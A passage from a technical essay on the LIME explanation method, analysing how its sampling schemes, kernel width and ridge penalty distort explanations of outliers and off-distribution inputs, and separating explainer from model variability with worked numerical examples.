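After weighting, the points form a bell curve around m with variance v. The same centre and variance appear in *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), which analyses a version of LIME that keeps the bins but uses actual distances for the weights. In that version, some values of ν can make the coefficient of an important feature zero.

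The default width makes ν² equal to 0.5625 times the number of features. With two features, ν² is 1.125. For an instance 5 standard deviations from the mean, the weighted points are then centred 2.35 standard deviations from the mean, which is 47% of the way to the instance. With ten features the centre is only 15% of the way, and with fifty about 3%.

The first factor in the formula shows how quickly the weights shrink. For n sampled points, d features and an instance at distance r from the mean, the expected total weight is n · v^(d/2) · exp(−r²/(2(1 + ν²))). Squaring the weights is equivalent to halving ν², so the same formula with ν² halved gives the expected sum of squared weights. These two quantities give the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted points that would carry as much information as the weighted ones. Both figures leave out the instance's own row.

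| Distance of the instance from the mean | Centre of the weighted points | Total weight of the sampled points | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2,647 | 3,890 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 318 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 7.4 | 90 |
| 7 | 3.29 | 0.026 | 2.4 |

*Two features, 5,000 sampled points, default kernel width; distances in standard deviations.*

The effective sample size of 2.4 in the last row is lower than in a typical run. It is a ratio of expected values, and the expected sum of squared weights in its denominator comes mostly from rare runs in which a sampled point lands unusually close to the instance. A typical run has no such point, and its effective sample size is nearer 10. Ten points are still very few for fitting a line, and their combined weight is only about 0.02.

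#### The ridge penalty

The total weight matters because the ridge penalty does not shrink with the weights. In binned sampling the penalty is negligible. Garreau and von Luxburg had to raise λ from 1 to 1,000 in one experiment before the penalty visibly shrank the coefficients. But in mean-centred sampling, the weighted errors for a distant outlier can be so small that the penalty exceeds them.

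For a linear f, each surrogate coefficient is approximately the true slope times S/(S + 1), where S is the weighted sum of squared deviations of that feature from its weighted mean. The coefficient is close to the true slope when S is in the hundreds, but only about 1% of it when S is 0.01.

The instance's own row always has a weight of 1, and its share of the total weight grows as the instance gets farther from the training data, from 0.3% at 3 standard deviations to 12% at 5 and 97% at 7. From about 5.8 standard deviations onwards, it outweighs all the sampled points together.

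Suppose f is the sum of two features, so both have a slope of 1, and the instance is extreme in the first feature and exactly average in the second. The expected weights then give the following results.

| Distance of the instance | Coefficient of the extreme feature | Coefficient of the average feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

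The penalty shrinks the extreme feature's coefficient less than the other one. The instance's own row lies far from the sampled points on the extreme feature, which increases S, but there is no such gap on the other feature. At 7 standard deviations, LIME would make the extreme feature look about twenty times as important as the other, although f treats them exactly alike. A reader would easily accept this explanation because it gives the most weight to the feature that makes the instance unusual.

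Comparing the surrogate's output with the model's at the instance does not show that the coefficients are far too small. In this example the surrogate's output is 6.93, very close to the model's 7, because the instance's own row pulls the fitted line towards itself. The same comparison did expose a wrong sign in an earlier example with bins.

If f is curved, the instance's own row can also distort the slope. Suppose the output rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the first feature goes from 0 to 3 standard deviations, then stays at 1. An instance at 5 is well inside the flat part, so the correct local slope is zero, but LIME would report about +0.15 per standard deviation. Roughly two thirds of this comes from the rising part of the curve, where most of the weighted points lie. The rest comes from the difference in output between those points and the instance.

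#### More features, or a narrower kernel

Adding features can raise the total weight and the effective sample size without bringing the weighted points close to the instance. For an instance 7 standard deviations out in a table with ten features, the total weight is about 55 and the effective sample size is about 1,700, so the coefficients would vary little from run to run. But the weighted points are centred only 1.06 standard deviations from the mean, so the coefficients describe the model's behaviour among ordinary cases.

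Narrowing the kernel does not help with a distant outlier, because it only changes the weights of the sampled points, and almost none are sampled that far out. With two features and an instance 5 standard deviations from the mean, the expected number of the 5,000 points that fall farther out than the instance is only 0.02. Bringing the centre of the weighted points 90% of the way to the instance would require ν² = 1/9, and the total weight of all 5,000 points would then be about 0.0065.

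The trade-off between locality and stability is easier for instances inside the data. In *LIME and Neighborhood*, Kopper simulated a feature with a slope of 5 up to a threshold and no effect beyond it. Kernel widths between about 0.1 and 0.7 recovered the correct local slope. Wider kernels averaged over both parts, while narrower ones gave coefficients that varied wildly over 100 repetitions. Kopper recommends the smallest width that gives stable coefficients. For an outlier, that width may be too large for a local explanation.

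Mean-centred sampling has the opposite problem in a gap in the middle of the data. In the firm with apprentices and older employees, the mean age is 41, so a forty-year-old has many sampled points nearby. About 63% of the sampled ages fall between 22 and 60, where the firm employs nobody. The surrogate can describe f accurately there, but f was trained on no data from that range.

### Instance-centred sampling

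Moving the bell curve to ξ solves the problem of missing neighbours. The weighted points centre on the instance, with the same variance v as before. With two features, the total weight is 2,647 and the effective sample size is 3,890 at any distance from the mean. The ridge penalty has almost no effect, and the instance's own row is again one of thousands.

The neighbourhood is centred on the instance, but it is not small. With the default width, the standard deviation of the weighted points in each feature is 0.73 times that of the reference data if there are two features, and 0.92 times if there are ten. A single extreme value in the reference data can make the neighbourhood much larger. In the column with 1,000 values from 0 to 100 and one of 10,000, the standard deviation is 316, compared with 29 without the extreme value. For an instance at 50, only about one sampled value in eight would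 fall between 0 and 100. Mean-centred sampling uses the same standard deviation, so an extreme value also spreads out its samples.

The main difficulty is that LIME evaluates f in a region where it had little or no training data. Suppose f was trained on 5,000 rows of normally distributed data. The largest value of a feature would typically be about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean. For an instance 5 standard deviations above the mean, about 90% of the sampled points lie beyond that largest value.

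Far from the training data, f's output depends more on the type of model than on the data. A linear model continues its slope indefinitely. A decision tree cannot place a split beyond its largest training value, so its output is constant past that point, as is a random forest's. LIME can therefore give very different explanations of the same outlier for two models that agree on nearly all the training data, each accurate for its own model. A model may do badly even near the edge of the data. Kopper's random forest followed a wavy curve closely except at the two ends, where there were fewer data points.

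This is not necessarily a fault of the explanation, because the prediction f(ξ) is itself an extrapolation. Someone who wants to know how f behaves around this applicant needs to know how it extrapolates. But the explanation is weak evidence about which features f uses for ordinary applicants, for whom its outputs reflect the training data much more directly.

A correct local slope can also fail to show the reason for a prediction. Suppose f has two features but uses only income, returning 0.9 for incomes more than 3 standard deviations above the mean and 0.3 for all others. For an applicant whose income is 7 standard deviations above the mean, instance-centred sampling gives income a coefficient of practically zero, because nearly all the sampled points also lie above the threshold. The coefficient is accurate, since no modest change in income would alter the output, but it doesn't show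 that income alone decides the prediction.

The other two kinds of sampling also give coefficients close to zero here, about 0.001 with bins and about 0.02 with mean-centred sampling, but they do so because few of their points cross the threshold or because the penalty shrinks the result. KernelSHAP would give income a value of about 0.6, the difference between this applicant's output and the average output. That comparison is more helpful than a local slope for finding out which feature made the prediction unusual.

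If a table has more features than the explanation may show (ten by default), the software fits all of them, then ranks them by coefficient times the instance's own value in the scaled data. In both kinds of sampling without bins, this ranking favours the features that make an outlier unusual, even if f responds much more strongly to others. For example, a feature with a coefficient of 0.02 on which the instance is 7 standard deviations from the mean scores 0.14, while one with a coefficient of 1 on which the instance is 0.1 standard deviations from the mean scores 0.10 and may be left out. With bins this does not happen, because every feature of the instance has the value 1.

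### What fails in each case

| Sampling | Where the weighted points lie | Would a new seed give the same result? | What fails for an outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binned (default) | In and around the outermost bins, never beyond the range of the reference data | Yes, closely, with 5,000 points | The outlier gets the same explanation as every ordinary instance in its bins |
| Mean-centred | Between the mean and the outlier, and closer to the mean with more features | Not for a distant outlier with few features; more often with many features | The points describe f elsewhere; with few features, the penalty also shrinks the coefficients and the own row dominates the fit |
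| Instance-centred | Around the outlier | About as well as for an ordinary instance, unless f is erratic there | f had little training data in the region, and a feature that decided the prediction can have a slope of zero |

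## What happens when the sampled points are themselves unrealistic?

An explanation can go wrong even for an ordinary instance, because the sampled points may be off-distribution. LIME draws each column of a table separately, so it keeps producing rows like a 20-square-metre flat with six bedrooms. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in methods that shuffle columns, which can create retired children or people who finished high school before they were born. The black-box model returns an output for any such row, and LIME fits the surrogate to that output along with the rest.

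### How many of the points are unrealistic?

Suppose a bank's reference data contain income and spending, both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.95. Only about 0.3% of real applicants have income and spending two or more quarters apart, such as income in the top quarter and spending in the second-lowest. But LIME picks the quarter for each column independently, so 6 of the 16 combinations, or 37.5% of the sampled points, are at least that far apart. One in eight sampled points combines the top quarter of one column with the bottom quarter of the other, compared with fewer than one in 50,000 real applicants.

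Switching the bins off doesn't help. The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a combination of values is, given the correlation ρ. For two features in standard deviations from their means, it is

D² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

With ρ = 0.95, an applicant two standard deviations above average in both income and spending has a D² of 4.1. One who is a single standard deviation above average in income and one below in spending has a D² of 40. For 99% of real applicants, D² is below 9.2. Mean-centred sampling exceeds that limit far more often:

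| Correlation in the reference data | Sampled points beyond the limit | Real rows beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1% |
| 0.95 | 51% | 1% |

The weights reduce this problem only a little. For an instance at the mean and the default kernel width, the points beyond the limit still carry 36% of the total weight when the correlation is 0.95. The problem gets worse with more columns. In a table with five such pairs of features, 97% of the sampled points would fall beyond the limit for at least one pair, compared with 5% of real rows.

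### What the model returns for them

As with distant outliers, f's outputs for such rows depend heavily on the type of model, but they also depend on chance differences in training. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) trained random forests on two features with a correlation of 0.9, where only the first affected the answer. When one feature was high and the other low, each tree returned an average from either the high or the low end of the data, depending on where its splits happened to fall. The forest's output therefore varied with both features there, although it followed the first closely within the data.

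A small example shows how unrealistic sampled points affect LIME's coefficients. Suppose the correct credit score is the applicant's income quartile, from 1 to 4, and a random forest gets this right for all realistic applicants. When income and spending are two or more quartiles apart, half of the forest's trees use income and half use spending. The figures in italics are the forest's outputs for these unrealistic combinations.

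| | Spending: 1st quarter | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income: 4th quarter | *2.5* | *3* | 4 | 4 |
| 3rd | *2* | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2nd | 2 | 2 | 2 | *3* |
| 1st | 1 | 1 | *2* | *2.5* |

For an applicant in the top quarter of both columns, LIME's explanation of the forest has coefficients of 1.17 for income and 0.83 for spending. For a model that uses income alone, they would be 2 and 0, even though that model agrees with the forest on about 99.7% of real applicants. Changing the kernel width doesn't alter these figures, because changing spending alone is enough to create an unrealistic row. Comparing outputs for this applicant doesn't reveal the problem either, since the surrogate and the forest both return exactly 4.

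A linear model applies the same formula to every row, however unrealistic. If income and spending are each coded by quarter from 1 to 4, the formulas "income" and "2 × income − spending" give the same score whenever both features fall in the same quarter. When the features are this strongly correlated, noise in the training data can determine which formula a regression comes close to. For a row with top-quarter income and bottom-quarter spending, the first formula returns 4 and the second returns 7, on a scale that ends at 4. LIME's coefficients for income and spending are 2 and 0 under the first formula, and 4 and −2 under the second.

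The differences between model types are sometimes small. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026) trained several types of model to reproduce an engineering formula for fuel consumption, then changed the ships' speeds by −20% to +10%. Linear models, which had the formula's own value among their inputs, matched it exactly. Tree ensembles deviated from it modestly at the edges of the range, gradient boosting the most.

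For neural networks, the evidence is mixed. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) trained 100 small networks, differing only in their random seed, on data with inputs of 0 and 1. The networks agreed at those two values but disagreed in between. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) found more regular behaviour: as inputs move away from the training data, the outputs often drift towards a constant, close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. If this drift occurs on LIME's unrealistic rows, LIME's coefficient for a feature partly measures how unrealistic the row becomes when that feature changes.

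Gruber warns that unrealistic points near the instance could distort the surrogate, but did not run into the problem and suggests that most common models are well behaved where data are thin. The forest above is well behaved in this sense, since all its outputs lie between 1 and 4, yet the surrogate's coefficients are still misleading. Hooker and Mentch found that shuffling exaggerates the importance of correlated features in forests and neural networks, but they exempt LIME altogether because they treat it as an approximation to the slope at the instance, which involves no extrapolation. That is fair for a very small neighbourhood around a realistic instance, but the default LIME software for tabular data does not use such a small neighbourhood.

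Unrealistic points can also affect explainers that fit something other than a line. *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (Bobek and Nalepa, 2023) examined two methods that fit a small decision tree to artificial samples and found "phantom branches", rules that apply to no real data. A user who consults such a tree to see what would change the decision may get an answer that no real person could match.

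### Text with words removed

For text, LIME creates each sampled point by removing words from the instance, and the result is seldom something a person would write. For each of 717 newsgroup posts, *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (Rahnama and Boström, 2019) compared LIME's samples with an equal number of similar training posts. With 20 or more samples, a statistical test distinguished the two sets for every post. With 200 or more, it also distinguished the classifier's outputs for the two sets for every post.

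These results are weaker evidence against LIME than they seem, because twenty shortened copies of one post would differ from twenty separate posts even if every copy read naturally. The differences were also associated with lower fidelity in only some cases.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) object to explanations that rely on unfamiliar inputs. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but the output for an unfamiliar input also depends on the random starting weights and the designer's settings. They call such explanations "socially misaligned". They reject an earlier objection, that nobody can tell whether a model does worse because it has lost information or because the input looks strange. They argue that this ambiguity doesn't arise for a single trained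 model, because removing the words changed its output.

One example is a classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, the explainer replaces the word with a mask symbol and compares the classifier's outputs for the two. Every explanation therefore depends on the classifier's output for a symbol that never appeared in its training data.

They also tested five ways of removing words from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa, two language models then in wide use, and took the loss of accuracy as a sign of how unfamiliar the altered texts were to the models. Accuracy fell least when words were hidden from the model's attention mechanism or replaced with the mask symbol. Deleting words outright, as LIME does, lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than the better of these two methods on one dataset. Averaging over plausible replacements from a language model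 was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, which is surprising because such replacements should make the texts more realistic. But accuracy is an imperfect measure of unfamiliarity, because a plausible replacement can be evidence for a different answer, as when "good" becomes "bad".

One remedy is to train the model on shortened texts as well. This raised accuracy on such texts by up to 22.9 points and lowered ordinary test accuracy by 0.7 points on average. However, the remedy only works for people who can retrain the model, and the explanations then describe the retrained model rather than the original.

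More recent work has returned to realistic replacements. *LIME-LLM* (2026) has a language model fill the gaps with fluent text, under instructions meant to change one thing at a time. On tasks involving sentiment, toxicity and syntax, it beat standard LIME by 34% to 135% in ROC-AUC, a measure of how well a ranking separates relevant items from irrelevant ones. The contrast with the 2021 result suggests that the choice of replacement matters as much as its fluency.

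### Images with patches blanked out

Filling a patch of an image with its average colour can fail because the fill may look too much like the original, or because the outline of the patch may reveal what was there. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) includes a photograph of a sticking plaster for which explanations using eight different fill colours all failed to identify the plaster as the most important patch. The paper's method, LILI, identified it by replacing patches with realistic content from an image-completion network.

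The network that fills in blanked areas can restore the object that was blanked out. For example, when a thin rim of some rose hips remained visible around the blanked area, the network filled the rose hips back in. LILI therefore widens each blanked area by a few pixels.

| | LIME | LIME-G (older completion network) | LILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from real images (lower is more realistic) | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
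| Agreement between runs (Kendall's W) | 0.889 | 0.723 | 0.852 |

*The first row compares 50,000 sampled images with 10,000 real ones. The second averages over 100 images, each explained ten times.*

Kendall's W measures agreement between rankings, here of the ten most important patches, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. LILI's samples were by far the most realistic, but plain LIME was the most repeatable. Realism does not simply reduce repeatability, though, since LIME-G had the least realistic samples and was also the least repeatable. Lindl and colleagues suggest that completion networks reduce repeatability because their fill for a patch depends on which other patches are missing, whereas LIME always fills a given patch with the same colour. Widening the blanked areas also makes neighbouring patches overlap.

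They also report that LILI's explanations scored better than LIME's, averaging −1.82 against −1.63 (lower is better). An explanation scores better if the model still recognises the object in a small crop around the highlighted patches. The gain is modest and was measured on 100 images. The test also stretches each crop to the model's input size, so it too relies on outputs for unnatural images. LILI took about 12 seconds per image and LIME about 4.

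### Should an explanation describe the model or the data?

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should describe a model's outputs for impossible rows or cover only inputs that can occur. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) sets out this dispute for Shapley values, which KernelSHAP estimates. One version fixes some features and draws the others independently of them, which shows how the model responds but includes impossible rows. The other draws the remaining features only from rows that match the fixed ones, which preserves the correlations between features.

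Sampling that respects the correlations between features gives credit to features that f never uses. For example, a model might return an applicant's income in standard deviations from the mean and ignore spending. For an applicant one standard deviation above average in both, independent draws give income a value of 1 and spending a value of 0. If the draws respect a correlation of 0.95, income gets 0.525 and spending 0.475, because knowing someone's spending is almost as good as knowing their income.

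Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between independent draws and draws that preserve correlations depends on the purpose. For a loan model, they ranked each applicant's features by importance and reset them to the average one after another. Predicted risk of default fell much faster when they used the ranking from independent draws. In a second test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and draws that preserve correlations identified more of those genes. The first result was nearly inevitable, because resetting one feature while leaving the rest alone is the change that independent draws measure. Both tests used linear models, which respond to a feature in the same way on realistic and unrealistic rows. The choice matters more for forests and neural networks, whose responses can differ between the two.

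*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) propose a minimum standard that both sides could accept: a feature should get no credit if it neither affects the output nor depends statistically on a feature that does. They show that Shapley values and LIME can violate even this standard when all features are independent and every sampled point is realistic. One of their examples is a model that uses one pair of features when another feature is negative and a different pair when it is positive. Shapley values credit both pairs for every instance because they average over rows where that feature is negative and rows where it is positive. Samplers that learn the correlations between features would not solve this problem.

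Unrealistic samples can also be exploited to make a biased model look harmless, which is a practical reason to screen for them.

The case for describing the model is strong when the user is looking for spurious features, because the user needs to know what f does when the feature no longer goes with the right answer, and the training data contain few or no such cases. The wolf classifier's training photographs, for example, included no huskies on snow, though huskies on snow are not unusual. But a retired child will never apply for a loan, so f's output for one does not show how it treats real applicants. LIME's sampling for tables mixes realistic rows that are rare or absent in the training data with impossible ones, and its coefficients do not show how much each kind contributed.

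## How unstable are explanations of outliers, and is the explainer or the model to blame?

The calculations so far predict that LIME's explanation of a distant outlier will change a lot from run to run with mean-centred sampling and few features, but hardly at all with the default bins. Very little published work tests these predictions directly.

The closest test is a small experiment by Gruber, in a book on the limits of interpretable machine learning by students at LMU Munich. Gruber trained a random forest to predict house prices from the 12 numerical features in the Boston housing data, then explained two instances 100 times each. One instance had the average value of every feature, and the other had the highest value. The middle 95% of the coefficients spanned a wider range for the extreme instance.

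Gruber used kernel density estimation for this comparison, an option in the R version of LIME that draws each feature from a smoothed copy of its distribution. Like mean-centred sampling, it samples mostly where the data are dense, so the result fits the prediction. But the comparison covers only one model, one dataset and two instances, which Gruber calls "a cherry-picked selection", and the chapter shows the widths only in a graph. The extreme instance also combines the highest crime rate with the most rooms and the highest taxes, so it is almost certainly off-distribution as well as an outlier. An instance that is extreme in only one feature might get more stable explanations.

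Gruber suggests that the forest's output may be rough around the extreme instance or, more likely, that there are too few sampled points near it. In the earlier two-feature example, the effective sample size was 90 at 5 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 3,890 at the centre. Random variation in a coefficient grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of centre to outlier sample size, so the lack of points alone would increase it by a factor of about 6.6. The ridge penalty shrinks both the coefficient and its variation by about a fifth, which leaves a factor of about five. To have the same effect, roughness would have to make the surrogate's errors about five times larger at the outlier than at the centre. That seems unlikely for a forest, whose output is flat beyond its outermost splits.

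On bike-rental data with only categorical features, Gruber compared an instance that had the most common category in every column with one that had the rarest. The intervals for the two instances were almost the same. However, Gruber had created some of these columns by cutting numerical features at the quartiles, so even the rarest category in them held about a quarter of the rows.

Gruber also explained ten randomly chosen instances ten times each. The average standard deviation of the coefficients fell steadily as the number of sampled points rose. But most randomly chosen instances are ordinary, so this doesn't show how many points are needed for a stable explanation of an outlier.

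In the same experiments, binning consistently gave coefficients with larger standard deviations than the other kinds of sampling did. These standard deviations are not directly comparable, because coefficients are differences in output with bins and slopes without them. The result therefore need not contradict the prediction that binned explanations of outliers are repeatable.

### Stability where the model is uncertain

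Newer and larger studies relate stability to the model's uncertainty, which is only an indirect measure of how much data lies near an instance. In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) trained five types of model on four tabular datasets. They estimated epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data, by measuring how much the models in an ensemble disagreed about an instance. They then disturbed the instances by adding noise, deleting values or shuffling values between rows, and compared how each explanation method, including LIME with 5,000 sampled points, ranked the features before and after. The rankings changed more where uncertainty was higher, and stability fell much more from medium to high uncertainty than from low to medium.

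This is evidence about input stability rather than repeatability, because the instance changed. Ensemble disagreement is also an unreliable guide to outliers. The trees of a random forest disagree wherever the classes overlap, even if there is plenty of data. They can also agree completely about a distant outlier, since an applicant with fifty times the median income may follow the same branches as the richest applicants in the training data. Uncertainty based on disagreement would then be low for the kind of instance that LIME has difficulty explaining.

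*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) proposes predicting how robust an explanation is from the robustness scores of the nearest validation instances. The method flags an instance whose own score is good but whose neighbours' scores are poor. An outlier's nearest neighbours may be far away, so their scores may not apply to it.

Research on data that change over time is even less relevant, because most instances in a shifted dataset can still have many neighbours, whereas an outlier has few. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports that fidelity declined slightly over four successive time windows for every type of model. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) shifted the correlations, means and variances of synthetic data and measured how much fidelity explanations lost. LIME and SHAP were among the methods that lost the most when the correlations shifted.

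### Differences between population groups

If sparse data harm explanations, people in small groups might get worse ones. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how often the surrogate predicted the same class as the black-box model for groups defined by sex or race. They also calculated how far the group with the lowest agreement fell below the average.

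| What the model predicts | Gap with logistic regression | Gap with a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| Passing the bar exam | 2.0 | 21.4 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Reoffending | 0.1 | 0.9 |

*Gaps for LIME in percentage points, averaged over five repetitions.*

Both columns use the same data and explainer, so the large differences in the first two rows must come from the model. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that a linear surrogate suits logistic regression better than it suits a neural network. Their results give less support to the idea that rarity is the cause. In the full audit, which also covered surrogates for entire models, the group with the worst explanations was not always the minority, and gaps remained after they trained the models on equal numbers from each group.

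*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) compared a majority and a minority group on fidelity, input stability, repeatability and the number of features in the explanation. For LIME, 3 of 27 comparisons showed a significant difference, when chance alone would produce one or two. Across all six explanation methods, most of the differences in fidelity and stability arose with neural networks, but LIME's three all arose with logistic regression. Repeatability differed significantly in only 1 of 36 comparisons, which involved LIME on German credit data, and even there the explanations varied very little for either sex.

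Neither study measured how unusual the individuals were. Someone in a small group can be close to the average on every feature the model uses, and extreme outliers can belong to the largest group.

### Instability without outliers

Explanations of ordinary instances can vary too, so an outlier's position may not be the reason its explanation varies. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) identify three sources of uncertainty in LIME: random sampling, the choice of settings, and variation across instances in how credible the explained model looks.

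One experiment used synthetic data spread evenly over eight features and divided into six regions, with three of the features determining the label in each region. A random forest was trained on these data, and LIME was then run 100 times on one instance from each region, none of them an outlier. The top three features varied between runs, and for several instances LIME mostly chose the features that separated the regions instead of those that mattered locally. In one of these cases, LIME found the right local features once the spread of the sampled points was reduced to a tenth.

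The same paper shows that the problem does not always occur. For a random forest that imitated COMPAS, a commercial system for predicting reoffending, LIME consistently picked the same features over 50 runs for each of two defendants. For a classifier of newsgroup posts about cryptography and electronics, LIME always picked the same three relevant words for one post, but only uninformative words for another. Zhang and colleagues treat such differences between instances as uncertainty in LIME. But if the classifier did rely on uninformative words for the second post, the explanation was right and exposed a weakness in the model.

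The type of model also matters in *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (Yaacov, Blake and Chockler, 2026), which compares explanations of models that predict how a business or hospital process will end from its steps so far. The researchers explained ten sequences from each of 22 datasets, using ten random seeds for each. LIME tended to be less stable in datasets with longer sequences. The rank correlation between sequence length and stability was −0.66 for neural networks but only −0.16 for gradient-boosted trees, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with 22 datasets. In a dataset whose sequences averaged 83 steps, the stability score was 0.36 for the network and 0.93 for the trees, where 1 means identical explanations.

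Yaacov and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing number of features, since longer sequences need more columns. Gruber found no clear effect when adding features to the housing and bike data, but those datasets have only a dozen or so features, while the process data can have thousands. Neither experiment compared typical with unusual instances as the number of features grew.

### How one training outlier bends a model

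*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) explains predictions by the gradient, which is the slope of the predicted probability with respect to each feature. Instance-centred LIME with a very narrow kernel estimates similar slopes by sampling. For many models, however, a formula gives the gradient exactly, so the explainer adds no noise and the model is responsible if the gradient is erratic.

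They added outliers to the training data of a Gaussian process classifier, whose predictions follow the labels of nearby training points. A single outlier bent the predictions around it, and bent the gradient more. A simple formula shows why. Suppose a model would return 0.1x without the outlier, and an outlier at x = 0 adds a narrow bump:

f(x) = 0.1x + 0.1 · exp(−x²/0.08).

At x = 0.2 the bump raises the output by only 0.06, but it changes the slope from +0.10 to −0.20. At x = −0.2 the slope becomes +0.40. If the bump were half as wide and just as high, the output would change by no more than before, but the steepest slopes on the bump would double.

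Baehrens and colleagues say of such cases that "it is the model here which is wrong". They propose averaging the gradient over a window around the instance. In the example, the average slope between −0.8 and 1.2 is 0.10, the same as the model would have had without the outlier. This average is better for judging what the data as a whole support, but someone who wants to know how the model in use would respond to a small change at x = 0.2 needs its actual slope there, −0.20, even though that slope depends on a single training point.

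An outlier can bend the model like this only if it was in the training data. Around a new outlier the model extrapolates, which can also produce misleading slopes. Far from its training data, the Gaussian process classifier returns a probability of 0.5. Moving outwards from a group of negative cases therefore raises the probability of the positive class towards 0.5, even if all the positive cases lie in the opposite direction. Baehrens and colleagues regard this as harmless because the slopes are tiny, but readers can see that only if they look at the sizes of the coefficients and not just their signs or ranks.

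### Separating the two sources of variation

A LIME explanation can vary because of the seed or because a retrained model behaves differently. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give a formula that separates these sources. Let Θ be a model drawn at random from those that training could have produced, and let R be the coefficient that LIME reports for one feature. If the seed is independent of the model, then

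Var(R) = Var(E[R | Θ]) + E[Var(R | Θ)].

E[R | Θ] is the coefficient for one model, averaged over all seeds, and its variance between models is the model variability. Var(R | Θ) is the variance between seeds for one model, and its average over models is the explainer variability. The formula is the law of total variance.

To use it, someone must run several seeds on each model. Chen, Yu and colleagues ran LIME with one seed per model, which, as they note, gives only the total. Suppose instead that a bank retrains its credit model four times and runs LIME with three seeds on each version. It records the coefficient of income for a central applicant and an outlying one:

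| | Central applicant, three seeds | Outlying applicant, three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.29, 0.31, 0.30 | 0.35, 0.12, 0.43 |
| Model B | 0.33, 0.31, 0.32 | 0.41, 0.81, 0.58 |
| Model C | 0.28, 0.27, 0.29 | 0.19, −0.22, 0.03 |
| Model D | 0.31, 0.28, 0.31 | 0.24, 0.59, 0.07 |

For the outlying applicant, the variance between seeds is 0.026 for model A, 0.040 for B, 0.043 for C and 0.070 for D. The explainer variability is the average of these, 0.045.

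The four models' average coefficients are 0.30, 0.60, 0.00 and 0.30, which have a variance of 0.060. Some of this is left over from the seeds, because each average rests on only three runs. Subtracting a third of the explainer variability, 0.015, leaves a model variability of 0.045. The same steps for the central applicant give much smaller figures:

| | Central applicant | Outlying applicant |
|---|---|---|
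| Explainer variability | 0.00015 | 0.045 |
| Model variability | 0.00022 | 0.045 |
| Total variance | 0.00037 | 0.090 |
| Standard deviation | 0.02 | 0.30 |

The average coefficient is 0.30 for both applicants, but for the outlying one the standard deviation is also 0.30. Half of the variance comes from the seeds and half from the models. Sampling ten times as many points would cut the explainer variability to about 0.0045, but the standard deviation would fall only to 0.22. Even with unlimited points it would still be 0.21. If the bank ran many seeds on only one model, it would see the explainer variability but miss the variability between models. These figures are invented, and in practice four models and three seeds would give only rough estimates.

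The answer also depends on how the bank retrains. If it changes only the random seed, every version sees the same data. A training outlier like the one in the bump example then bends every version the same way. The slope at x = 0.2 is −0.20 each time, so comparing the versions doesn't show that the slope depends on a single data point. If the bank instead draws a new training set by sampling its rows with replacement, each draw has about a 37% chance of leaving the outlier out. The slope would be about −0.20 in 63% of the versions and +0.10 in the others, a standard deviation of 0.14.

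The split also doesn't settle by itself whether the explainer or the model is to blame. Model variability is how much LIME's average explanation differs between models, which depends on where LIME samples. With the default bins, two models that agree throughout the reference data but disagree completely around an outlier get almost the same explanation there, so both kinds of variability would be close to zero.

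The opposite can happen when features are correlated. For example, the two credit-score formulas got income coefficients of 2 and 4 because LIME sampled unrealistic points, but the variance formula counts this difference as model variability.

### Should the explanation of an erratic model be erratic?

Instability in LIME's explanations is sometimes justified, because a faithful explanation of an erratic model should be erratic too. Whether it is justified depends on what changed between one explanation and the next.

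If only LIME's seed changes between runs, any differences in its coefficients are sampling noise. The black-box model is still the same function, however jagged, and for given settings LIME would approach a single set of coefficients with unlimited points. The model does affect how much noise there is. Gruber made a random forest smoother by raising the number of trees from 1 to 91 and the minimum leaf size from 1 to 10, and LIME's coefficients became more repeatable. With gradient boosting, they became less repeatable for as long as additional trees kept reducing the training error. LIME therefore needs more sampled points to explain a rough model repeatably.

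The objection can be right if the instance has changed slightly, because a model's slope can change even when its output is stable. Dai and colleagues argue that different explanations of similar instances cannot credibly all be correct, and they cite evidence that explanations can be unstable even when the model is stable. But in the bump example, the outputs at −0.2 and 0.2 differ by only 0.04, while the correct slopes are +0.40 and −0.20. An explainer that gave both instances the same local slope would be more stable but less accurate. The stability scores of Mikriukov and colleagues also do not show whether a changed ranking reflects a real change in the model's behaviour. Querying the model at more points between the two instances would help to check this.

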